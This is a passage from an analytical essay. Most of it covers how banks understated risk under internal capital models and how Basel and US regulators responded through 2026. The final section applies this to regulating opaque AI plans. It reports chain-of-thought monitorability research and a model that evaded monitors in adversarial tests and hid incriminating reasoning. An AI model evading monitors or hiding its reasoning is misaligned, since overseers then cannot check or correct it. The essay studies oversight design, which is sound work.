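The banks reported less risk in the approved portfolios, but more of the borrowers in them defaulted. Banks initially recorded similar losses in approved and other portfolios, but they often recognise the full loss only years later. When Behn and colleagues included banks' later corrections to whole portfolios, losses were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher in the approved portfolios.

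A recession does not explain these errors well. Models based on past data should predict too few defaults in a downturn and too many in a recovery. In the waiting portfolios, the estimates were close to actual defaults in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, roughly as expected, since the German economy began to recover in 2009. But in the approved portfolios, the banks underestimated defaults in all five years.

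The interest rates suggest that the banks knew which loans were riskier. Approved loans needed less capital, which should if anything have made them cheaper for borrowers, but the banks charged more for them, even when lending to the same firm in the same year. However, the register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayment schedules and company accounts for a fairly small part of the sample. Rates can also differ because of competition or the terms of a loan. The pricing evidence is strong mainly because it agrees with the evidence on defaults and losses.

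Different versions of the study give different headline figures. In their 2016 working paper for the European Central Bank, Behn and colleagues reported that banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. In the 2021 text, which has the same abstract as their 2022 article in the *Journal of Finance*, they emphasise a comparison between the two groups of loans. The gap between actual and predicted defaults was 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points larger in the approved portfolios than in the waiting ones, depending on the year. This figure is larger because the estimates for the waiting portfolios were mostly too high.

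The published article also makes a stronger claim about motive than the 2016 paper, which concluded that simpler rules may work better when complex ones are too hard to apply. The article says that banks "optimized" the rules to reduce their requirements, and that banks with more to gain underreported more.

### The same firm at two banks

Averages could be misleading if the approved portfolios contained different kinds of companies. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from at least two of the 45 banks and had one loan in an approved portfolio and another in a waiting portfolio.

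Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two such banks in 2010. Both must estimate the probability that it defaults within a year. The size of each loan and its collateral should not affect this estimate, because the calculation accounts for them separately. Yet if the bank whose portfolio was awaiting approval reported 0.50%, the bank whose portfolio was already approved would typically have reported between 0.36% and 0.39%. Across the sample, estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements. Correcting an error of that size for the median loan would raise its capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

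The capital shortfall was much larger than that for the whole set of loans, because the worst errors were on the loans that looked safest. The next table sorts the approved loans into quartiles by the default probability the bank reported.

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of those reported | Capital per 100, reported | Capital per 100, actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
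| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed 76% more capital, or another €34.7 billion, against the unsecured part of these loans. The safest-looking group accounts for €24.4 billion of this. It had the most unsecured lending, and a small reduction in the estimated default rate lowers required capital the most in that group.

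Some of this pattern would appear even if every bank were honest. Sorting loans by an imperfect risk estimate puts many accidental underestimates in the lowest group and many accidental overestimates in the highest. Actual defaults in the highest group should therefore be lower than reported. In the German data they were higher even in that group, so random error cannot explain the whole pattern.

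Behn and colleagues then compared banks that had more and less to gain from lower requirements, using only loans in approved portfolios. For the same firm in the same year, banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities. The quarter of the sample with the lowest capital ratios (below 9.9%) clearly underestimated defaults, while the quarter with the highest (above 16.7%) overestimated them. Banks that depended more on lending for their income also reported lower default probabilities than those with large investment-banking businesses.

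Larger banks underreported default probabilities less than smaller ones did, even though they could best afford specialists in lowering risk weights. Behn and colleagues suggest that large banks may have had easier ways to lower their requirements, such as through their estimates of loss given default or their trading models. This is possible, but the evidence on default probabilities alone does not show it.

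### How an approved model came to underestimate risk

The banks do not seem to have lowered the default probabilities they reported for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to an approved model. Behn and colleagues followed individual lending relationships through the change and found no significant drop. The underestimation was concentrated in new loans. Banks underestimated default risk more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010.

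Behn and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't require anyone to tamper with a model. These models rely mostly on company accounts, but a bank can also include judgements, such as how good a firm's managers are. Suppose a loan officer hears that a borrower is about to lose its biggest customer. After the reform, recording this raised the bank's capital requirement, which it had not done before, so the officer had a reason to leave it out. The bank still uses the model the supervisor approved, but the information going into it has become more favourable. They compare this to Goodhart's law and say that their paper is not about outright fraud.

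The European Central Bank's 2013 review of bank assets is a partial outside check. The 25 German banks it covered had to add about €3 billion to their provisions for company loans. The additions tended to be larger at banks with a higher share of loans under internal models, though the correlation was a modest 0.33.

The reform also changed competition between banks in Germany. After it took effect, banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that stayed with fixed weights. Much of the additional lending went to companies with low reported default probabilities, as the Committee had intended, but banks underestimated defaults most for these same companies. Smaller banks could not afford the modeling systems, so they lost business to larger competitors that needed less capital for similar loans.

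### Could the differences be honest?

A bank accused of gaming its models can reasonably reply that honest banks' results also differ. Two honest banks can reach different risk estimates if one has data from a severe recession and the other has only a few good years. Their average risk weights will also differ if one lends to utilities and the other to restaurants. Some national supervisors may also insist on cautious assumptions that others do not require. A simple comparison of average risk weights cannot distinguish any of these causes from gaming.

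The Basel Committee has run exercises in which banks apply their models to identical test portfolios, so differences in business mix don't affect the results. Differences in data and supervision still can, and when banks disagree, the results don't show which of them is wrong. Banks also know they are being tested, so they may answer more carefully than in their ordinary reports.

Plosser and Santos (2014) compared the ratings that different banks gave the same borrowers. This also removes the effect of differences in business mix, but it uses real loans. Colliard cites their work and the German study as evidence that differences between banks' ratings are compatible with regulatory arbitrage. Behn and colleagues say the Plosser and Santos study confirms their own findings in a different setting.

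Mariathasan and Merrouche instead compared each bank's risk weights before and after its supervisor approved its models, which removes lasting differences between banks. But a fall in weights after approval is hard to interpret, because the Committee wanted banks to get a small discount for using models. Behn and colleagues calculate that German loans with an average standardised weight of 61.6% would have averaged 59.0% under the formula, without any change in the estimates. A bank may also have moved towards safer borrowers, as the reform was meant to encourage.

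The German comparison addresses more of these explanations at once. It compares estimates for the same firm in the same year, and all the banks were under German supervision, so neither business mix nor differences between countries can explain the difference. The statistical tests also control for anything that made one bank's estimates generally higher or lower than another's in a given year, such as a longer run of data.

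Approved models may still have differed from those awaiting approval for reasons unrelated to capital. Supervisors approved the more developed models first, and Behn and colleagues found that these were better at telling which borrowers would default. They argue that better models should have made smaller errors. This does not quite follow, since a model can rank borrowers correctly and still set all their default probabilities too low. The comparisons within approved portfolios are stronger evidence against this possibility, because every loan in them was under an approved model and the error still varied with the bank's incentive.

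The weak banks' errors mostly reduced the capital they had to hold. Bad management could explain why banks with little capital also had poor models, but poor models alone would produce errors in both directions. A purely honest explanation is therefore very unlikely for German banks as a group, although the evidence cannot show what any particular banker intended.

### Trading models and their penalties

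A 1996 amendment to the first accord let banks use their own models for trading risk, several years before Basel II. A bank using such a model reports the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days, or two or three days a year. If losses exceed that figure too often, the bank's capital requirement rises by up to a third, and the supervisor may require it to revise the model.

This test is much quicker than any available for loans, but it has not stopped banks from understating trading risk. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) studied 17 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2019. Banks whose models had failed more often were less likely to report a change to a model that required more capital, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the penalties worked as intended.

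Sizova also describes a study by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), which found more underreporting from 2006 to 2013 at banks that had started with larger trading businesses. They found signs of strategic underreporting near the point where penalties began, but not where penalties were already fairly high. This suggests that banks paid attention to the penalties, even though the penalties were too weak to make them report accurately.

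Colliard offers a way to tell whether banks choose optimistic risk models to save capital or by honest mistake. Stricter capital requirements should lead more banks to choose optimistic models if they are trying to save capital, but should have no effect on their choice if they are making honest mistakes.

Sizova's evidence fits the first explanation. In 2013 American regulators changed their rules to capture trading risk better. Afterwards, American banks reported 35% less risk, and underreporting rose by 50%. This evidence is not conclusive, because the sample is small, the reform took place in only one country, and market conditions may have contributed. Still, better measurement alone should not have increased underreporting.

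### Why it paid to underestimate risk

Banks gained immediately from reporting a low estimate. In the worked example, reporting a default probability of 0.5% instead of 1% lowers the capital required on a loan of 100 by about 1.8. If capital costs 5 percentage points a year more than debt, a bank with €10 billion of such loans saves around €9 million a year, though Admati and Hellwig would put the saving lower.

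Banks could gain this way because their own risk estimates determined their capital requirements. The German results were much more pronounced under the advanced version, where banks estimated the loss given default and the exposure as well as the default probability. If the errors had come mainly from the difficulty of predicting defaults, control over the additional estimates should have mattered less.

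Supervisors also knew less than the banks did. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and German supervisors lacked the staff to examine all the models waiting for approval at the same time. Even if they examined a model carefully, they could not learn what a loan officer had heard about a customer and decided not to record.

Outside ratings seem to have limited underreporting. Behn and colleagues found weaker results among the roughly 0.1% of the German firms that had a rating from an outside agency. They suggest that banks were reluctant to underreport where a supervisor could compare their figure with a published one. The finding is only suggestive because this group is very small.

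Banks could defend almost any single estimate because loan defaults vary so much from year to year. In a large portfolio with a true default probability of 0.5%, the assumptions behind the Committee's formula imply that 1% or more of the borrowers would default in about 13% of years. So if a bank reports 0.5% and then sees 1% default, it can plausibly say that its model was right and the year was bad. A supervisor who suspects that the true figure was 1% all along may need many years of results to prove it, and meanwhile the bank holds less capital than that figure would require. German banks had to check their approved models annually and correct them if the results were inconsistent with actual defaults, but the underestimates lasted throughout the five years of the study.

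None of these conditions is unique to banking, and most would probably hold for an AI developer that judged how legible its own AI's plans were.

Colliard shows that regulators could in principle get honest reports by penalising a bank whose losses are improbable under its own model. This is harder when models differ mainly about rare, very large losses. A bank with an optimistic model can operate with little capital, and the supervisor cannot learn that the model was wrong until such a loss occurs. That loss may leave the bank insolvent, and then a fine or a higher capital requirement no longer deters it. Penalties can easily come too late for loans, because it may take a severe recession to test the model.

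## How regulators restricted the models, and where those restrictions stand

During the crisis of 2007–2009, investors lost confidence in banks' risk-weighted ratios and, as Esho recalls, compared banks by simple leverage instead. In response, the Basel Committee limited internal models but did not abolish them. Between 2010 and 2019 it added a ratio that ignores risk weights, put a floor under the models' results, stopped banks from modelling some portfolios, and rewrote the rules for trading.

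### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio requires a bank to have capital of at least 3% of its total exposures, however safe they look. Only Tier 1 capital counts, which is mostly shareholders' equity. Exposures include guarantees and promises to lend as well as the assets on a bank's balance sheet, so a bank can no longer keep assets out of every capital calculation by moving them to a conduit and guaranteeing them.

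The leverage ratio also limits what a bank can gain from low risk weights. Basel III requires Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets, before buffers. The two minimums are equal when a bank's average risk weight is 50%, and below that the leverage ratio is stricter. If a bank has exposures of 1,000 and its models produce an average risk weight of 30%, it needs 18 of capital under the risk-weighted rule and 30 under the leverage ratio. If it lowered its estimates until the average weight fell to 25%, it would still need 30.

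### The output floor

The 2017 standards set the output floor at 72.5% of the standardised figure. If the standardised approach gives risk-weighted assets of 100 and the bank's models give 55, the bank must use 72.5. Its required capital at 8% rises from 4.4 to 5.8. Lowering the models' figure further, to 40 for example, would not reduce the required capital.

The floor limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic estimates, but the bank can still use its models to cut its requirement by up to 27.5%. A bank whose models put its requirement at 90% of the standardised figure has the same reason as before to get it down to 72.5%.

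The capital requirements of banks constrained by the floor now depend only on the standardised weights. Those weights treat many borrowers alike, so these banks again have a reason to pick the riskier ones.

### Portfolios banks may no longer model

Some loans default so rarely that banks have almost no history for estimating their risk. The 2017 standards therefore stopped banks from using the advanced version of the internal ratings-based approach for loans to large companies and other banks. A bank may still estimate how likely such a borrower is to default, but it must use the regulator's figures for the resulting loss, which removes one of the easiest ways to lower its capital requirement.

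The Committee also banned internal models for shareholdings and for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. Where it still allows models, it set minimum values for their inputs. For example, a bank cannot report a default probability below 0.05% for a company. That minimum is too low to correct much of the error in the German data, because the error was largest for the loans that looked safest.

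### The trading-book rules

Banks had been able to reduce the capital they had to hold against a company's debt by keeping that debt in a trading account. The new rules specify which instruments belong there and restrict transfers. If a transfer lowers a bank's capital requirement, the bank must hold additional capital equal to the reduction.

The rules also change what a trading model measures. The old measure, the loss exceeded on only 1% of days, leaves out how large the losses on those days might be. The new measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, or the worst 25 of 1,000 trading days.

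| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on the worst 25 days | 10 on each day | 10 on 20 days, 100 on 5 days |
| Loss exceeded on no more than 1% of days | 10 | 10 |
| Expected shortfall | 10 | 28 |

Under the old measure a bank could move from A to B without needing more capital.

Supervisors now approve trading models one desk at a time, and a desk must return to the standardised approach if its model does not match its actual gains and losses. A bank also needs extra capital for risks with too few real market prices to support a model. The threat of losing permission to use a model may deter banks more than the new formula does, since Sizova found that American banks underreported more after regulators improved the measurement of trading risk in 2013.

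### Simple rules or risk-sensitive ones

These limits made the rules longer. Hernández de Cos says that the Basel framework runs to around 1,850 pages and that the revised standardised approach for trading needs about twice as many inputs as the one in Basel II. He worries that such complexity makes a bank harder for its board and supervisor to oversee, and favours large banks that can afford specialists.

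Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England made the best-known case for simplicity in a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*. They compared about 100 of the world's largest banks just before the crisis and found that a plain leverage ratio was better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing the banks that later failed from those that survived. In their view, a formula with many parameters fits past data too closely to predict well. But many of those banks faced no leverage requirement in 2006, so they had no reason to manipulate the ratio. With a requirement in place, it might have predicted failure less well.

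The Committee objected in 1988 that an unweighted ratio rewards riskier assets, and that objection still applies. The bank with exposures of 1,000 and an average weight of 30% has a risk-weighted requirement of 18 and a leverage requirement of 30. If it sells 100 of government bonds with a weight of zero and lends the money to companies at a weight of 100%, its risk-weighted requirement rises to 24. The leverage requirement is still higher, at 30, so the bank needs no more capital even though it has taken on much more risk.

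Banks can also reduce their exposures on the day the regulator measures them. A bank with capital of 30 and exposures of 1,100 has a leverage ratio of 2.7%. If it lets 100 of overnight lending lapse on the last day of the quarter, it can report 3% and lend the money again the next morning. Benjamin Munyan's *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015) used daily data on the American market for short-term loans backed by securities, and found that dealers owned by foreign banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from it at each quarter-end. Many foreign banks reported their leverage on that day, while American banks reported averages.

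Averaging is the obvious remedy, and American regulators now propose it for another requirement, the surcharge on banks whose failure would most damage the financial system. Staff explain in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) that several of the measures used to calculate the surcharge would become averages of daily or monthly values, to discourage banks from making temporary adjustments at year-end. The surcharge would also change in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so a bank just above a threshold would save a fifth as much by shrinking below it.

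Esho concedes that simple rules are easy to arbitrage and that complex ones become "just as prone to arbitrage and gaming". He personally prefers simplicity and conservatism to a little more risk sensitivity, but he defends the Committee's compromise of having both a leverage ratio and a risk-weighted ratio, so that either can be the stricter one for a given bank at a given time. This compromise is probably the best answer available. The leverage ratio still limits a bank that understates its risk weights, and the risk-weighted ratio eventually limits one that loads up on risky assets. But this works only while both ratios are reasonably strict.

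### From a 19% increase to a cut

In July 2023 the American regulators proposed a version of the 2017 standards that was often stricter than the Basel text. By their own estimate, the largest banks would have needed about 19% more capital. According to a comparison published by Mondaq, a legal news site, the proposed risk weights were 20 percentage points above Basel's for home mortgages and 10 points above for other retail loans.

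The banks fought the plan and, according to Schroeder's Reuters report *Pourquoi les banques de Wall Street souhaitent que les démocrates soutiennent leur plan*, persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press for changes. In September 2024, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the work, outlined a milder version with an increase of about 9%, but the regulators never issued it. Barr gave up his supervisory post early in 2025 but remained a governor. Michelle Bowman took over the supervisory post.

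On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 for a new package, with Barr dissenting. The three federal bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC) set out the main proposal for the largest banks in *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). It would abolish internal models for credit and operational risk and keep them only for trading, according to the law firm Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). The Federal Reserve separately proposed a lower surcharge.

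| Change | Effect on the largest banks' requirements |
|---|---|
| New Basel III rules alone | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge alone | −3.8% |
| Both together | −2.4% |
| Both, with changes to the stress test | −4.8% |
| All of these, with the 2025 change to the leverage ratio | −6.0% |

The last figure, equivalent to $60 billion, comes from *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (Barr, 2026) and covers all Tier 1 capital at the banks subject to the surcharge. The other figures cover only common equity. Staff told the board that requirements across the whole banking system would fall by about $117 billion, a little under 6% of the system's Tier 1 capital.

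The new Basel III rules would therefore raise requirements slightly, and the reduction comes from the surcharge, the stress test and the leverage ratio. The Federal Reserve has already approved changes to the stress test, which estimates what a bank would lose in a severe recession. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the vote on 30 September was again 6–1.

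The regulators took comments on the March proposals until 18 June. One of the banks' remaining objections concerns credit lines that a bank may cancel at any time, such as the unused part of a credit card limit. Banks need no capital for these lines today. The proposal would count 10% of them, so at full risk weight a bank would need 0.8 of capital for every 100 of unused credit. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that banks warn of less credit for customers, while regulators doubt that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis. Their doubt is reasonable, given how much banks lost before 2008 on short-term commitments that had needed no capital.

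Regulators had still not issued a final rule by early December 2026. Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, reports that the Federal Reserve asked a court in mid-November to dismiss a lawsuit over the proposals because they were still pending. Bowman told a House of Representatives committee on 1 December that she expected to finish the rule before the end of the year. According to Portfolio, bankers and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the text. Schroeder reports that some banks would also like Democratic support on the board, because a later administration would find a bipartisan rule harder to reverse.

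### What a floor would still do in the United States

The US proposal would drop the output floor, as the press has reported. Barr says it "rejects that output floor entirely", and Jones Day reads it the same way. How much protection this removes depends on how far banks could still lower their capital requirements by using their own models, which is what the floor limits.

The Basel floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets. If credit and operational risk follow standardised rules anyway, the modelled and standardised totals can differ only in trading. Suppose a bank has 900 of risk-weighted assets from credit and operational risk, plus 100 from trading under the standardised approach or 55 under its own models. Its total with models is 955, far above the floor of 725, which is 72.5% of the standardised total. If models reduce the trading figure by 45%, as in this example, the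 floor would take effect only if trading made up more than about 61% of the bank's standardised total, so the missing floor would make no difference to most banks.

The proposal instead caps the capital requirement for trading at the standardised figure, and Barr has a better case against that.

| Models' figure for trading | Floor of 72.5% applied to trading alone | US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 72.5 | 55 |
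| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 130 | 130 | 100 |

Under the proposal, a trading model can lower a bank's capital requirement below the standardised figure but never raise it above. If the standardised figure is 100 and an approved model gives 130, the supervisor has evidence that 100 is too little, yet the bank does not have to hold more. A defender could answer that without this limit, the bank might avoid models and use the standardised approach.

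American banks would also lose a stricter safeguard they have now. The largest must calculate their requirements in two ways, one of them standardised, and satisfy both, which works like a floor of 100%. Jones Day says the standardised calculation is the one that constrains most of them. Barr wanted to keep both calculations because they assess risk differently.

In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, Bowman (2026) calls the abolition of internal credit models the most significant departure from the Basel standard and points out that it leaves American banks with higher capital charges than their foreign peers. That comparison is fair, but most of the largest American banks would give up little compared with today's rules, because their credit models do not usually determine how much capital they need.

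The proposal would still rely partly on banks' own judgement. A company loan would carry a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank judges the borrower to be investment grade. Banks would make this judgement themselves because American law does not let bank regulators rely on outside credit ratings. The lower weight would cut the capital for a loan of 100 from 8 to 5.2. The 2023 proposal allowed it only for companies with publicly traded securities. The new one drops that condition, and the regulators estimate that about 53% of the largest banks' company loans would qualify. Many of these companies are surely good borrowers, but the proposal combines a large gap between two risk weights with a bank's own judgement about which one applies, and banks exploited both features under earlier rules.

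### Loosening both ratios

In November 2025 American regulators also relaxed their leverage ratio. The largest banking groups had needed 2 percentage points more than the 3% minimum. Now the extra amount is half of each group's capital surcharge under the international method, which is less than 2 points for every American bank. The regulators argued that the ratio should be a backstop, and that a strict one discouraged banks from holding safe assets such as government bonds.

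In a dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr had objected that the change reduced the largest banks' loss-absorbing capital and gave them an advantage over smaller banks. In March 2026 he added that the change's supporters had called its effect minimal because the risk-weighted rules were so strong, and that the board now proposed to weaken those rules too. By his figures, the March proposals cut the Tier 1 requirements of the largest banks' main deposit-taking subsidiaries by 2.3 percentage points more than they would have under the old leverage ratio. The case for loosening the leverage ratio was reasonable while the risk-weighted rules stayed in place, but it is weaker once both are loosened.

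Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* blames banks for the pressure on the leverage ratio because they expanded without adding capital to match. But banks did not choose all of that growth. Federal Reserve staff observed that government borrowing and central-bank policy during the pandemic also filled banks with low-risk assets.

### The case that the old rules were wrong

Bowman argues that excessive requirements on low-risk business restricted credit and pushed lending to companies outside the banking rules, without making banks much safer. Her best example is mortgage servicing, the business of collecting borrowers' payments for a fee. A large bank must now subtract its servicing rights from its capital once they exceed 10% of its common equity, so each additional $100 of rights above that limit requires $100 of capital. Under the proposed risk weight of 250%, the bank would have to hold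 only $20 against the same rights at the 8% ratio. Christopher Waller, another governor, said at the March meeting that mortgage business had largely moved to nonbanks and that he doubted anyone had intended this.

Regulators also say that the stress test and the new Basel rules would require banks to hold capital twice for the same trading and operational losses. Whether regulators have corrected for this or gone too far depends on how broadly trading is defined. Staff calculated that, with the stress-test changes included, capital requirements for market risk, narrowly defined, would fall by about 6%. They would rise moderately if derivatives and the related operational risk were also counted.

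Barr's strongest evidence that the package does more than correct mistakes is its treatment of banks outside the largest group. The companion proposal for these banks adopts most of the main proposal's lower risk weights and omits most of the higher ones. Capital requirements would fall by 3% at other large banks and by 7.8% at smaller ones. A neutral attempt to match capital to risk would probably have raised some weights as well.

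The dispute over wholesale funding, short-term money that banks borrow from other financial firms, is similar. This funding was supposed to account for 20% of the score that determines a bank's surcharge, but it has accounted for about 30%, and the proposal would bring it back to 20%. Barr thinks the higher share means banks rely on this unstable funding more than regulators had realised, which he sees as a reason to keep the surcharge on it. He cites its rise from about 30% to 40% of risk-weighted assets between 2016 and 2024. Staff replied that it had stayed at around 20% of total assets. Both figures can be right, because banks had added many assets with low risk weights. When asked whether lenders had become more likely to withdraw this funding in a crisis, staff said their analysis had not covered that.

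Hernández de Cos reviews research that supports the regulators on the shift to nonbanks. But in that research, banks with more capital also tend to lend more over the medium term, so it does not show a lasting shortage of credit. Staff expected the March proposals to make bank failures and crises more likely only by an "immaterial" amount, and to leave capital within the range that economists consider optimal. That range can justify quite different requirements because, as Hernández de Cos warns, it is wide and sensitive to assumptions.

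Banks' warnings about cost also deserve some caution. Esho describes estimates of how the final Basel III rules would change the minimum capital of 29 large international banks. In 2017 the median estimate was an increase of about 8%, and some banks expected increases of 20 to 50%. By the end of 2024 the median was roughly zero and the extreme estimates had disappeared. Esho suspects that some banks had adjusted their business and that some had inflated their early estimates.

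### Competitive equality as a reason to wait

Competitive equality was an argument for adopting a common rule in 1988, but governments have since used it as a reason to postpone rules they had already agreed on.

The European Union began applying most of the 2017 standards in January 2025, but postponed the trading-book rules by a year and then, in June 2025, by another year to January 2027. The European Commission said it wanted to keep European banks competitive while American and British plans remained unclear. In January 2025 the British regulator moved its own start date to January 2027, citing competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about the United States. It later proposed delaying the rules on internal trading models until January 2028. In Washington, Bowman warned that excessive requirements could make American banks less competitive, and said the United States should not impose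 costs on its consumers merely to align with Basel.

Each of these decisions is understandable for a government that expects others to be lax. In 1987 the United States and Britain overcame this problem by threatening to close their markets. Now the United States, the largest market, is departing from the standard, and other countries can't easily threaten to shut out American banks. Barr mentions only a mild form of this pressure, saying that adoption would help assure foreign regulators that American banks face strong enough standards.

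More detailed rules also make it easier to find a rival who is more lenient in some respect. The first accord had one prominent number, which a country either met or did not. Today an American official can point to the internal credit models that European banks still use, and a European official can point to the lack of an output floor in the American package. Federal Reserve staff maintain that the package as a whole would still be stricter than Basel. But the Committee grades each area separately in its peer reviews, so the American trading rules could still get a poor grade.

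Barr counts more than 20 material departures below the Basel standard and fears a "race to the bottom" if other countries follow. The American decision to go without an output floor could do more harm abroad than at home. The United States would have few models left for a floor to limit, but European banks use models for much of their lending, so copying the decision would remove a limit that affects them.

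So far there is more evidence of delay than of a race. By October 2025, according to Esho, the credit and operational risk rules were in force in more than 80% of the Committee's member jurisdictions. The delays were concentrated in trading and related derivatives rules, which typically account for about 5% of risk-weighted assets. Countries had also found these rules difficult to implement because they were complex. However, the EU's output floor will not reach the full 72.5% until 2030, so European banks have several more years to cite the American decision and ask for a lower floor.

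## How a limit on opaque AI plans could be measured, and how developers could game it

An AI rule modelled on the capital ratio would treat the plans that a developer's systems carry out as the ratio treats a bank's assets. Each plan would have an opacity weight, for instance zero if reviewers understand it, 50% if they understand part of it and 100% if they cannot judge it. The sum of the weighted plans would be the developer's opacity-weighted actions. No regulator uses such a measure, so the forms and numbers below are illustrations.

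A plan has no stated size the way a loan has an amount. If the grid operator's four thousand changes are treated as one plan, they count no more than a new maintenance date for a single transformer. If each change is treated as a separate plan, the developer can lower its total by bundling them. A regulator would need a measure of size that the developer can't easily alter, such as the share of the grid's load that a plan affects.

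### Three forms of the limit

| | Ban | Cap | Matching review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No opaque plan may go ahead | Opaque plans may make up at most 5% of actions by size | Each opaque plan needs a set amount of independent checking |
| Who judges | Reviewers the developer did not choose, before the plan starts | Outside assessors, afterwards | Outside assessors, before the plan starts and while it runs |
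| Sample | Every plan above a minimum size | A random sample of completed plans | Every plan the developer declares opaque, and a random sample of the rest |
| Test | Reviewers predict the plan's consequences and look for planted errors | The same test, repeated to estimate a share | The same test, plus planted faults that the checking should catch |

A ban is the simplest rule to state, but people would have to read every plan. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) called it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. Under a ban, a barely legible plan would face no penalty, while a barely opaque one couldn't go ahead at all. This is the largest possible step at the boundary, and banks restructured their lending to avoid much smaller ones.

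Assessors can check a cap by sampling plans, but the sample has to be large. Suppose they draw 100 plans at random and find five opaque. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 11%, so they cannot tell whether the developer has kept to a 5% cap. To estimate a share of 5% to within one percentage point, they would need about 1,800 plans.

Existing rules require far fewer samples. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers who sign must send the EU's AI Office five randomly chosen samples from each relevant model evaluation, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Those samples help outsiders judge the evaluations and were never meant to estimate the share of plans that are opaque. If one plan in ten were opaque, five random samples would include no opaque plans 59% of the time.

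Matching review is the closest to a capital requirement, because the developer may take more risk if it adds more protection. But more reading does not help if qualified reviewers cannot judge the plan. The checking would then have to take another form, such as an independent simulation or a reversible trial in one district. Even then, the protection is weaker than capital, because capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, while checking does not protect against a fault the checkers miss.

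### Testing whether reviewers understand a plan

Reviewers may sincerely believe they understand a plan when they do not, so assessors need something better than their word.

One way to test whether engineers can understand the grid plan is to have them read it and predict which power lines would come close to their limits if the largest plant failed on a January evening. Assessors check the predictions against an independent simulation, then compare the engineers' score with that of engineers who have not seen the plan. If the first group gets 62% right and the second 60%, the first group learned almost nothing from the plan. The test's weak point is the simulation, which may be wrong in the same way as the plan.

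The other test uses planted errors. Assessors take 40 sound plans, put a serious fault into 20 of them and ask reviewers to pick those out. Finding 18 of the 20 means little if the reviewers also rejected 16 of the sound plans, because then they were rejecting nearly everything. The sample is also small, so a result of 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between 68% and 99%. A fault that a person thought of is also probably easier for another person to find than one that arose from four thousand interacting changes.

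### What researchers can measure now

Researchers have mostly measured something narrower, called monitorability. Many current AI systems write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A system's monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can flag signs of misbehaviour by reading this text.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, gave two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. On hard tasks, the usual design forces a model to write, because a long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text at some point. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway. The researchers, who came from most of the leading AI companies, also warned that developers could easily lose this ability to monitor models. Training that rewards only correct answers may let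 the text drift away from readable English, training that rewards reasoning for looking good may make it less honest, and new designs may let models reason without writing.

They suggested testing how readable the text is, how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, whether changing the text changes the answer, and how often monitors catch misbehaviour. They asked developers to publish the results and use them when deciding which models to train and release. But they conceded that nobody knew what level of monitorability was enough for safety, and a regulator would have to know that before setting a limit.

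Later work turned some of these suggestions into scores. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes all the reasoning needed for the answer) separately, by asking an AI model to grade the text. This takes little effort and is useful for tracking change, but an AI grader may follow reasoning that a human reviewer cannot. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of monitorability and examined how it changes with longer thinking and more training.

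On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that its findings came largely from such adversarial tests. But its standard tests also showed a decrease in monitorability, according to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

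Astra also behaved better than its predecessor by OpenAI's own measures. In a simulation of 54,000 internal tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. So a model can become safer on average while becoming harder to check. A regulator who set opacity weights by how often a model misbehaves would have lowered Astra's weight just as its reasoning became harder to monitor.

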